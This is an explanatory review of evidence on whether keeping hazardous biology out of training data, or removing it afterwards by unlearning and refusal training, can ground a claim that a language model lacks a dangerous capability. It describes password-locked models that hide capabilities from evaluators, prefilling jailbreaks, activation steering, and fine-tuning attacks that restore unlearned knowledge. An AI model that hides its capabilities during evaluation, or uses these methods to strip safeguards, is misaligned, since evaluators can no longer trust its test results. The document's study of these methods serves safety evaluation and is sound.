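# Never taught or made to forget: data exclusion and post-training removal as grounds for saying an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

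## Two ways a model can lack a capability, and what a claim of inability says

A large language model is a program that produces text, and most of its abilities come from the text it learned from. That text includes much published science, so a capable model may be able to help with harmful work, such as making a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices with such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

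A developer can base a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability on either data exclusion or post-training removal. Data exclusion, also called pretraining data filtering, means keeping text on a chosen subject out of everything the model trains on. Post-training removal covers any attempt to take away or block a capability after the initial training. It includes unlearning, which is further training meant to erase specific knowledge, and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests whether or not it could answer them.

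### How a model comes by its knowledge

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that set how strongly each unit of a network affects the next. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, and each wrong prediction changes the weights slightly. This produces a base model with broad knowledge.

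Some developers then add a shorter stage, called midtraining or annealing, with a higher share of high-quality and specialist text. Hazardous science tends to appear in specialist text, so excluding it requires filtering the annealing mix as well as the pretraining text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data exclusion, used a 50-billion-token annealing mix in which about 30 per cent of the text came from academic papers and encyclopaedia articles (a token is a word or a piece of one).

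Post-training turns the base model into a product. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is continued training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, and outsiders can do it too. We call it adversarial fine-tuning when an outsider fine-tunes a model to restore or add a capability that the developer tried to withhold.

Besides the knowledge in its weights, a model can use information in its prompt, which includes whatever the user types and whatever a search tool fetches. This requires no change to the weights. An open-book test includes the passage containing the answer in the prompt, while a closed-book test omits it, so the model has only its weights to rely on.

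Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, whereas users reach a closed-weight model only through the developer's interface, where the developer can watch for misuse and block it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. Any safeguard inside open weights therefore has to hold without further help from the developer.

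### Three states behind one score

Suppose three people hand in blank papers at a Korean translation exam, and all three score zero. Anna never studied Korean. Ben grew up in Seoul but promised a friend he would fail. Clara reads Korean well but gave up because the examiner allowed only five seconds per sentence.

Language models can fail in the same three ways. Like Anna, a model may never have acquired the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and no Korean, so it never learned Korean.

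Ben's counterpart has the knowledge but suppresses it. The clearest examples are *password-locked* models, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to train them. Each problem appears twice in the training data, once on its own with a weak model's answer, and once with a password before and after it and a strong model's answer. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Without the password, the trained model performs like the weak one, although it is still able to give the better answers. More generally, a suppressed capability is one that a model does not show but that returns with little effort.

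A model can also have the knowledge but not use it. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. One system answered at once and said "sugar cube", while another wrote out its reasoning first and correctly answered "coffee bean". Because these were different systems, the example illustrates unused knowledge but doesn't prove that the first system had it. Asking a model to write out its steps or showing it a few worked examples is a familiar remedy, and may raise its score without adding knowledge to its weights.

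An ordinary test cannot separate the three states because it records only the model's answers. Lee and colleagues showed this directly. They trained a bilingual model of the same size as their English-only model, using a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the gap between the two models' predictions fell close to zero. (They measured the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability.) Judged by its answers, the bilingual model then knew no more Korean than the English-only model.

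Then they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model regained the language quickly, while the English-only model learned it slowly, from scratch. As a control, they had also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The difference therefore came from something left over in the bilingual model's weights. The result also held for arithmetic, with multiplication and division in place of Korean. These were tiny models, and Korean made up half of the bilingual one's training text, so the speeds are weak evidence of how fast a commercial system would relearn. But the experiment still shows that two models can give the same answers and differ in what their weights retain.

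For this reason, a test that varies only the prompt gives a lower bound on capability, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) states. The paper's experiments drew hidden answers out of eleven password-locked models by steering their activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing a prompt) without changing their weights.

### The four parts of an inability claim

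In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, sketches a safety case for a current model, based on an "inability argument": the system poses no unacceptable risk because it is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers had until then relied mainly on arguments of this kind.

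A complete claim of inability specifies the model, the task, the resources supplied to the model, and the budget of the person trying to get the model to do the task. The last two are easy to leave out, but whether the claim is true often depends on them.

Whether a model lacks a capability can depend on the resources its user has. A developer might exclude every text on mechanical watches from the training data and then say, "This model cannot explain how to service a 1950s chronograph." That claim may well be true for a user who types in the question and has an evening to work on it. It is probably false if the same user pastes the service manual into the prompt, since the model then only has to read. A hobbyist with the weights, a rented graphics processor and three hundred manuals could fine-tune the model on them and then ask the question without a manual in the prompt. Whether the claim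 would still be true has to be tested, and the result may differ between three manuals and three hundred. For a company that can pretrain the model on unfiltered text, the claim is false.

Real measurements in biology show the same pattern. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of research papers. *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI's summary of its own study, reports that a model trained without the relevant text scored close to guessing when given only the question, but close to an unfiltered model when also given the abstract.

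For the budget, Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor:

- ordinary users, who rely on published tricks and ready-made tools;
- skilled developers, with a single machine and public fine-tuning software;
- professional teams, able to retrain all of a model's weights;
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computing power compare with a developer's own.

They add that the levels interact. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, and an ordinary user then only has to download it. A claim about an open-weight model should therefore state the budget of the most capable person willing to share the modified model.

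*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) requires an inability claim to hold even if the developer published the system and lifted every restriction, so a model's refusal does not count as evidence. The developer must show that the model fails a set of stand-in tasks even after fine-tuning for those tasks, and that such fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever the model can do.

### WMDP-Bio, the test in most of the experiments

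An open exam on how to build a biological weapon would itself be a hazard, so researchers test less dangerous, related knowledge as a proxy. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected expert-written questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions test knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous kind.

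The biology part, WMDP-Bio, covers six areas, including dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons, and viral vectors, which are viruses that carry genes into cells. One question is which vector works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, a fact that any gene-therapy researcher would need. WMDP-Bio has 1,520 questions in one version of the paper, but later studies, such as the unlearning paper *ICCU* (2026), use 1,273.

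Each question has four options, so a guesser scores 25 per cent on average. Over 1,273 questions, a guesser would score between about 22.6 and 27.4 per cent nineteen times in twenty. A score of 30 per cent is low, but above the range expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues compared their public questions, which serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models, tested before and after unlearning, scored about the same on both sets. This is decent support for the proxy, but the sample is small and the questions test only the recall of facts. As O'Brien and colleagues say, real misuse may require other abilities, such as interpreting images or working through many steps with tools. Li and colleagues accept that a high score does not make a model dangerous. Their claim that a model with a low score likely lacks the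 knowledge is harder to accept, because a password-locked model would also score low while still having the knowledge.

A model can answer many WMDP-Bio questions correctly without knowing the biology they test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. When they showed three language models the four options without the question, the models scored 50 to 55 per cent. They therefore built two stricter versions of the test. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868 "robust" ones. The second has 1,076 completion-style questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the researchers check which answer it rates as the most probable continuation. Their unfiltered model scored 53 per cent on the full test, 43 on the robust questions and 36 on the completion-style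 ones. A score in the forties or low fifties on the original test is thus weak evidence of knowledge, and comparisons between studies depend on which version each one used.

They also checked whether their filtered models were failing as Clara did, because filtering might have removed so many exam-like documents that the models handled the format badly. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after screening out those with biological research content. On the robust questions, the filtered model rose from 33.9 to 35.8 per cent and the unfiltered one from 43.6 to 45.6. The gap between them hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

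### The argument from exclusion and the argument from removal

The argument from exclusion starts with the training record. If a capability depends on text that was absent from training, the argument goes, it cannot appear with little effort. Tse and colleagues put this strongly, saying that a downstream user cannot reactivate what the model never learned. EleutherAI gives the everyday example of a model without bomb-making knowledge, which is little help to a bomber even if it never refuses a question.

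Each premise can fail. The filter may miss some of the text among hundreds of millions of documents. The model may also not need that text if it can work out the missing facts from related ones that the filter let through. Tse and colleagues concede that research has not yet established which training content produces which capabilities. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is only about how much effort it would take to teach the model the capability, and it gives no protection against a user who puts the missing text in the prompt.

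A developer who argues from removal says that a capability is gone because the model was trained to lose it and tests no longer find it. Li and colleagues made this case for unlearning. They argued that even if someone jailbreaks the model, that is, tricks it out of its refusals, it lacks the knowledge that a malicious user needs. Their method lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on WMDP-Bio, while its score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. They also trained simple classifiers to read the correct option out of the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. But they reported that the method does not stop someone with the weights from teaching the knowledge back, so their claim fits a closed model, whose users never hold the weights.

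Other writers set no limit on the budget. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a set of templates for developers, offers as a sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". It also offers the sample claim that safety training enforces refusal across the tested scenarios. Such refusals are evidence about what people can get by asking the system, but not about what they could get by modifying it.

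*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* allows that an inability argument could in theory rest on an understanding of the system instead of on capability tests. Data exclusion provides some of that understanding, because what went into the training data doesn't depend on how the model behaves when tested. Post-training removal starts with a model that had the capability, so anyone relying on it has to rule out suppression, which requires trying to bring the capability back.

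## Unlearning and refusal training: what comes back

Most methods of post-training removal have two parts. One changes how the model handles the target domain, the subject the developer wants removed. The other preserves the model's behaviour on the retained domain, which is everything else. It is hard to do both. When Li and colleagues applied an older unlearning method, LLMU, to Zephyr-7B, the model's WMDP-Bio score fell only slightly, to 59.5 per cent, but its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

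### How the methods work

Refusal training operates on the model's answers. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied it to hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. GPT-4 wrote the questions from technical documents. For each hazardous question, the preferred answer was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected answer was the correct one. For harmless questions they swapped the two, so that the model would keep answering them. Half of the training examples were hazardous questions, a quarter were harmless ones, and a quarter were ordinary conversation.

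A model trained this way learns to begin its response to certain requests with a refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that anyone who gets past that opening can still get the harmful answer. In their tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a refusal-trained model from Meta, complied with 12.4 per cent of harmful requests when they asked plainly and 84.9 per cent when they supplied the opening words of the answer.

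RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works inside the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer hands its activations to the next. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to minimise

loss = ‖h(target text) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(retained text) − h₀(retained text)‖²

Here h is the activations of the model being trained, h₀ is the activations of a frozen copy of the original, u is a random direction chosen in advance, c is a large number, and α is the weight on the second term. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector, so the later layers receive noise instead of content. The second term penalises any drift from the original activations on all other text.

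Li and colleagues first used a "novice" direction as the target, which they computed by comparing the activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" with those for "You are an expert at bioterrorism". They later replaced it with the random vector. The first version updated only the chosen layer and the two before it, which keeps compute low enough for a model with 34 billion parameters. For the retained text they used Wikipedia articles instead of ordinary biology papers, because training on text too close to the target domain tended to restore the knowledge.

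Circuit breaking, from Zou and colleagues, also edits activations, but it has no fixed destination for them. It only requires that the activations on harmful text point at right angles to the original ones:

loss = a·max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + b·‖h − h₀‖ on retained text

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the first term vanishes once the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. Training starts with all the weight on this term. By the end, a has fallen to half its starting value and b has risen from zero to the same value. A model trained to refuse may never enter the harmful state that the method is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues solved this problem by training on harmful answers with the requests removed, and they added examples of refusals to the retained text.

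Circuit breaking cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average rate of harmful compliance from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent across plain requests and nine kinds of attack, while the model's MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. The attacks manipulated prompts or activations, and none changed the weights.

### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what fine-tuning does to a model's existing capabilities. In one experiment, they took a small model that had learned to count letters in a string, with nearly all its training on the letter a, and fine-tuned it to count b's. The fine-tuning strings always held exactly one more b than a's, so the model could answer correctly by counting the a's as before and adding one. Judged by its answers, the fine-tuned model had lost the ability to count a's,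 but the ability came back when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 of its neurons.

They call the added piece a "wrapper", meaning a small, local change on top of a capability that stays nearly intact. This explains why a capability can vanish from a model's answers after a little training and return after a little more. The account has limits, though, because in their own experiments fine-tuning did alter the underlying computation with a larger learning rate, and with strings that offered no shortcut. Gentle fine-tuning usually produces a wrapper, but a harsher procedure might change the capability underneath.

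Jain and colleagues also tested the idea on small models that had learned to write children's stories with plot twists, which they fine-tuned to stop including the twists. They compared these with a control that most later studies lack, a model whose pretraining had contained no twists. Under one of their procedures, the fine-tuned model and the control both began with twists in 12 per cent of their stories. After 30 steps of training to bring twists back, the fine-tuned model was at 56 per cent and the control at 31 per cent. After 300 steps they were at 69 and 44 per cent, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only a few stories, so the exact gaps are unreliable. However, the training-loss curves also suggest that the fine-tuned model relearned twists faster than the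 control learned them.

A compatible explanation concerns the shape of the training loss. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is an unlearning method that trains a model away from answers to hazardous questions without training it to refuse instead. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, NPO leaves a model in a sharp minimum of its training loss, so a small change to the weights is enough to move the model out of that minimum.

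### Recovery from data that cannot teach the answer

If fine-tuning only hides a capability without removing it, the capability should return even when the new training data contain nothing about it. Testing for this is much more telling than retraining on the target domain. Suppose a developer makes a model forget the founding dates of 800 institutions, and an outsider then fine-tunes it on a list of those dates. If the model now answers correctly, it may have recovered the old knowledge or learned the dates from the list. The speed of learning can help distinguish the two, but only when compared with that of a model that never knew the dates. If the outsider fine-tunes on recipes instead and the dates come back, they must still have been in the weights.

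Deeb and Roger (2024) built a test on this reasoning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They count information as removed only if the weights after unlearning have zero mutual information with the correct answer, or I(U(θ); Y) = 0. For example, if a model has lost the date the World Health Organization was founded, its weights should not predictably differ from what they would have been had the date been 1949 instead of 1948.

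Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so they estimated it. They gathered sets of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, in which knowing some facts does not help in guessing the others. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. The model would have to guess at the 157 if unlearning had removed everything, but it might answer them correctly if it had only learned to withhold such facts in general, since retraining could undo that.

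The results fitted the habit explanation. With RMU and two other unlearning methods, at settings that lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 per cent, the retrained models reached at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not prevent this recovery. In one RMU run, Deeb and Roger made the unlearning strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25 per cent, and most of the "forgotten" dates still came back.

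The test depends on the two groups of facts being independent. Deeb and Roger could check this fully only for a set of invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2 per cent after retraining, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For the real facts, they had to rely on careful selection. The invented birthdays were also an exception to the other results: when the researchers taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods held recovery below 35 per cent. Knowledge from brief fine-tuning seems easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining, so a developer who tests unlearning on facts added for the purpose will probably overestimate how well it works.

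A poor result on this test is strong evidence of suppression, but a good one does not prove removal, since a method could hide each fact separately. The test also applies only to facts, because a skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

Łucki and colleagues needed far less data to restore the scores. They compared models unlearned using RMU and NPO with their refusal-trained model, all based on Zephyr-7B. The original scored 64.4 per cent on WMDP-Bio, and the three treated models scored between 27 and 30. The researchers counted the most probable of the four options as the answer even where the model would have refused, so refusals alone could not lower the score. They then fine-tuned each model on ten passages from a set of biology texts that excludes the hazardous material. The RMU model's score rose to 61.6 per cent, the refusal-trained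 model's to 57.0 and the NPO model's to 52.7. With 1,000 such passages, all three recovered fully.

They also raised the scores without any training. Cancelling particular directions in the activations brought the RMU model to 64.7 per cent, slightly above the original. Adding an opening passage to the prompt, optimised with access to the weights, brought it to 53.9 per cent. This weakens the argument that unlearning protects a closed model even when someone jailbreaks it, although users of a closed model would have to find such a passage without seeing the weights. RMU had one advantage over refusal training, which was that a method for reading likely answers from the middle layers recovered almost nothing. It was more vulnerable than refusal training to fine-tuning on the ten passages.

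Those ten passages came from biology, the same broad field as the test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) proposes that similar sentence structure drives this kind of recovery more than a shared topic does. If so, not every harmless dataset will undo unlearning, and the data from a developer's customers might happen not to. Recovery would still indicate that the knowledge had been suppressed rather than erased, because passages with similar grammar but none of the facts cannot supply those facts.

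### Tampering as a way to evaluate models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues turned such attacks into a general method of testing. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, saved each at eight points in training, and added one published model, for 65 models in all. They tested these models with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model itself. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

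| Model | WMDP-Bio, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A model treated with ELM, another unlearning method, regained everything it had lost. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples added more than 25 points. Only TAR, which was designed to withstand tampering, did so, but this counts for little because its conversation score shows that the model could barely write.

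Some of the fine-tuning attacks used papers from the target domain, so the table alone does not show whether the attacks uncovered knowledge the model still had or taught it that knowledge. However, it seems unlikely that a model could learn that much biology from one step, and the results agree with those of Łucki and colleagues.

The circuit-breaking row matters most for someone claiming that a model lacks a capability. A developer who tried only prompts would have seen the score rise from 26 to 28 per cent and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering raised the same model's score to 66 per cent. Che and colleagues therefore recommend testing even closed models by tampering, although their users cannot tamper with them. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks raised the score at least as much as the best prompt attack did. Fine-tuning also did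 at least as well on 60 of the 65 when compared with private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. A score after fine-tuning can thus serve as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. This estimate provides a useful margin of safety but is not guaranteed to hold, because it rests on one family of models and has already failed in a few cases.

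### What newer methods changed

These experiments tested methods published by 2024, on models with seven or eight billion parameters. Researchers have since put much of their effort into developing methods that withstand such tests. They had proposed dozens of defences by February 2026, when *TamperBench* (2026) gathered attacks and defences into a common testing framework.

Some unlearning methods do make the removed capability harder to recover. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports an experiment in which Zephyr-7B was retrained, after unlearning, on samples from the WMDP-Bio target data. Plain NPO brought the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy down to 26 per cent, and retraining on 60 samples raised it to 63 per cent. With the added "immunization" step, the same retraining raised it only to 36 per cent. That is a real gain against retraining on very few samples, but 36 per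 cent is already above the range expected from guessing, and the experiment leaves open what 6,000 samples would do. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) likewise reports that its own method leaves lower accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after Deeb and Roger's test. It also states that current methods generally lack robustness and that the reason they are so easy to reverse is poorly understood.

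In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) list what a model should keep, such as medicine, and make it forget the rest, whereas unlearning usually starts from a list of what to forget. They sample text from the model and train it on that text to spread its predictions evenly over every possible next token, while fine-tuning it as usual on medical questions. When a prompt produces such even predictions, the system returns a stock refusal.

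The method was very effective against jailbreak prompts, cutting their success rate from between 10 and 53 per cent on the four models tested to at most 0.3 per cent. By design, it also causes a large loss of ability. One model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71 per cent to below 1 per cent.

Sasaki and colleagues then fine-tuned a treated model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and the attack success rate rose to about 40 per cent. This rate includes harmful answers whether or not they are correct, so it is a looser measure than a WMDP score. But everyday instructions teach little harmful know-how, so the researchers reasonably conclude that the model's harmful capabilities were "suppressed rather than fully erased". They recommend the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards, which rules out open-weight release.

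### The case for removal, and the fresh student

Even so, developers can use removal, unlike data exclusion, to address a hazard that nobody foresaw when choosing the pretraining text. Removal requires no new pretraining run and relatively few examples. Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages of hazardous biology per method, and at most as many of ordinary text. Removal can still be worthwhile for a closed model, since prompt attacks had little effect on circuit breaking.

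Removal also became more durable when Lee and colleagues added distillation, training a "student" model to reproduce a "teacher" model's predictions. Their bilingual model had kept traces of Korean because it started from weights that once held the language, so they gave the student new, random weights. They suppressed Korean in a bilingual teacher with one of three ordinary unlearning methods, then trained the student to match the teacher's predictions on the pretraining text. When they tried to teach the student Korean, it learned far more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model pretrained on filtered data. The outcome depended on the teacher, and distillation helped less in a parallel arithmetic experiment where RMU had damaged the skills it was supposed to keep.

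Training a student from random weights costs about as much as a new pretraining run, which gives up one of removal's main attractions. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights only partly before repairing them by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

With α at 0, nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1, the student starts from scratch. Higher values of α made the student more resistant but required more computation. At its strongest setting in the small-scale experiments, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could add the unlearning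 step at little extra cost.

There is less evidence for realistic hazards. For WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, and set α to only 0.25. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but the model lost almost five points on MMLU, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining corpus contained. This explanation is plausible but untested at the scale of a commercial model.

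A student model with random starting weights only partly counts as never taught. It inherits no weights from a model that knew the subject, so it has no old capability that is merely suppressed. But the distillation text still includes the target domain. The student trains on Korean documents, although it learns to match the unlearned teacher's predictions rather than the words that actually follow. Whether it acquires the knowledge depends on what those predictions still reveal. A teacher that scores no better than chance may still give the right answer slightly more probability than it should, and distillation copies the whole distribution.

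*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students memorise less of their training text than models trained on it directly, though it cites earlier work on machine translation in which students typically inherited what their teachers had memorised. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) study how a student can pick up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, an effect that arises when the two share base parameters. A student with random weights does not meet that condition, but an UNDO student might, since at an α of 0.25 its starting point retains three-quarters of each original weight. Nobody has shown that hazardous knowledge passes to students this way, but the possibility is a reason to treat the two kinds of student differently.

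A fresh student therefore behaves much like a never-taught model, but its developer has weaker documentation to support an inability claim. The training record still contains the hazardous text, and the teacher once learned it, so the developer must use relearning tests to show that little of that knowledge reached the student.

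## The Deep Ignorance study: filtered models under adversarial fine-tuning

A fair comparison of exclusion with removal needs two models that differ only in their training data. Lee and colleagues built such pairs from very small models. *Deep Ignorance* did the same with models of 6.9 billion parameters and hazardous biology as the target domain. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first posted the study in August 2025 and published it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on filtered versions of it, and kept the architecture, the number of training tokens and the other settings the same. Any difference in the models' knowledge of hazardous biology should therefore come from the filtering.

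Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then on the 50-billion-token annealing mix. One run takes about five days on 128 high-end graphics processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. Few groups outside the large developers can afford experiments like this. As a result, much of the public evidence on data exclusion at this scale comes from one set of models.

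### A keyword list and a classifier

The web pages alone come to about 410 million documents, and reading them all with a large language model would take a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built a two-stage filter that begins with a keyword search. For the keywords, they started from 24,453 scientific papers that Li and colleagues had collected alongside WMDP-Bio as examples of the target domain. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted specialist terms from 15,231 of these papers, then classified each term by whether it related to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Many of the remaining terms still look harmless, including "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine".

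Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91 per cent of the total, pass without further checks. The rest can go to the second stage, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text belongs to the target domain. The researchers made it by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so the classifier removes a document even if it estimates only about a one per cent chance that the document is hazardous.

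Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear on the web in a lecture or an exam. To prepare the classifier for other formats, the researchers had another model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. The rewriting took about half of the computation used for filtering, but the whole pipeline added at most 0.83 per cent to the computation for one training run.

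The study's main results come from two versions of the filter:

- The "strong" filter removes every document with two or more listed terms and never consults the classifier. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents.
- The "weak" filter treats the pretraining text in exactly the same way, and uses the classifier only on the annealing mix, where it removed 4.96 per cent.

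The researchers used only the keyword list to filter the pretraining text for both of the main filtered models. In the weak version, they replaced the documents removed from the annealing mix with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

Both versions of the filter remove a lot of harmless text. For example, the weak filter removed from the annealing mix an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news item on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering.

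### How many target documents slip through

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites 44 per cent precision at 98 per cent recall for this filter, meaning that 44 per cent of the documents it flagged belonged to the target domain and that it flagged 98 per cent of the documents in that domain. The paper attributes these figures to a "classifier", but they are the keyword list's test results.

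These numbers allow an estimate of what the list missed in a corpus of 400 million documents. It flagged 8.42 per cent of them, or about 33.7 million. At 44 per cent precision, 14.8 million of those belonged to the target domain and 18.9 million did not. At 98 per cent recall, the 14.8 million make up 98 per cent of all the target documents, and the remaining 2 per cent got through:

missed = flagged × precision × (1 − recall) / recall

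missed = 33.7 million × 0.44 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 300,000

That is about twelve times the number of papers in Li and colleagues' collection. On this estimate, filtering cut the target domain from nearly 4 per cent of the pretraining documents to less than 0.1 per cent, but the model would still have been trained on some material about the subject.

The estimate is fragile because neither number may hold outside the test. Precision depends on how common the target documents are and how closely the harmless ones resemble them. About 36 per cent of the test documents belonged to the target domain. The harmless ones were mostly biology papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. The published figures imply that the list flagged about 69 per cent of these harmless documents, but it flagged only 8.42 per cent of all documents in the real pretraining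 text. If precision on the real text were 10 per cent, the formula would give about 70,000 missed documents.

An error in the recall figure could shift the estimate in the opposite direction. Most of the target documents in the test were scientific papers, or rewritten versions of them, from the same collection that supplied the keywords. A forum post that describes a technique in everyday words, or in another language, might contain none of those keywords. The test also included some target documents from ordinary web pages, but the researchers had drawn them from pages the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss them. Adding them raised the measured recall from 98.02 to 98.21 per cent, the rise expected if the list caught every one. If recall on ordinary web text were 90 per cent, the list would have missed more than 1.6 million target documents.

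O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's errors on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They argue that the filter must have caught enough, since the filtered models scored so low. Judging a filter by the model it produces is reasonable, but the result may not hold for a larger model. Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models learn more from each example, so a leak that taught these models little could teach a bigger one more. Shilov and colleagues also tested leaks directly, using a small model and Spanish stories as the material to be filtered out. The model quickly got better at predicting Spanish once even a few of the stories got past the filter.

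### Scores before tampering

O'Brien and colleagues relied on their two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, one with 868 robust multiple-choice questions and the other with 1,076 completion-style questions. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either. The last column gives the average score on MMLU and three tests of everyday reasoning and reading (PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag).

| Model | Multiple choice | Completion style | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
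|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

On the 1,076 completion-style questions, both filtered models score within the range expected from random guessing. A guesser would score between about 22.4 and 27.6 per cent nineteen times in twenty.

The multiple-choice result is weaker. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the weakly filtered model 9 points above, so filtering only halved the margin. Either some knowledge got through the filter, or the models could still find answers from patterns in the answer options. The completion-style scores favour the second explanation, since real knowledge should have raised those too. But the two versions of the test have slightly different questions, and recognising a right answer is easier than producing one,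 so a little knowledge may well remain.

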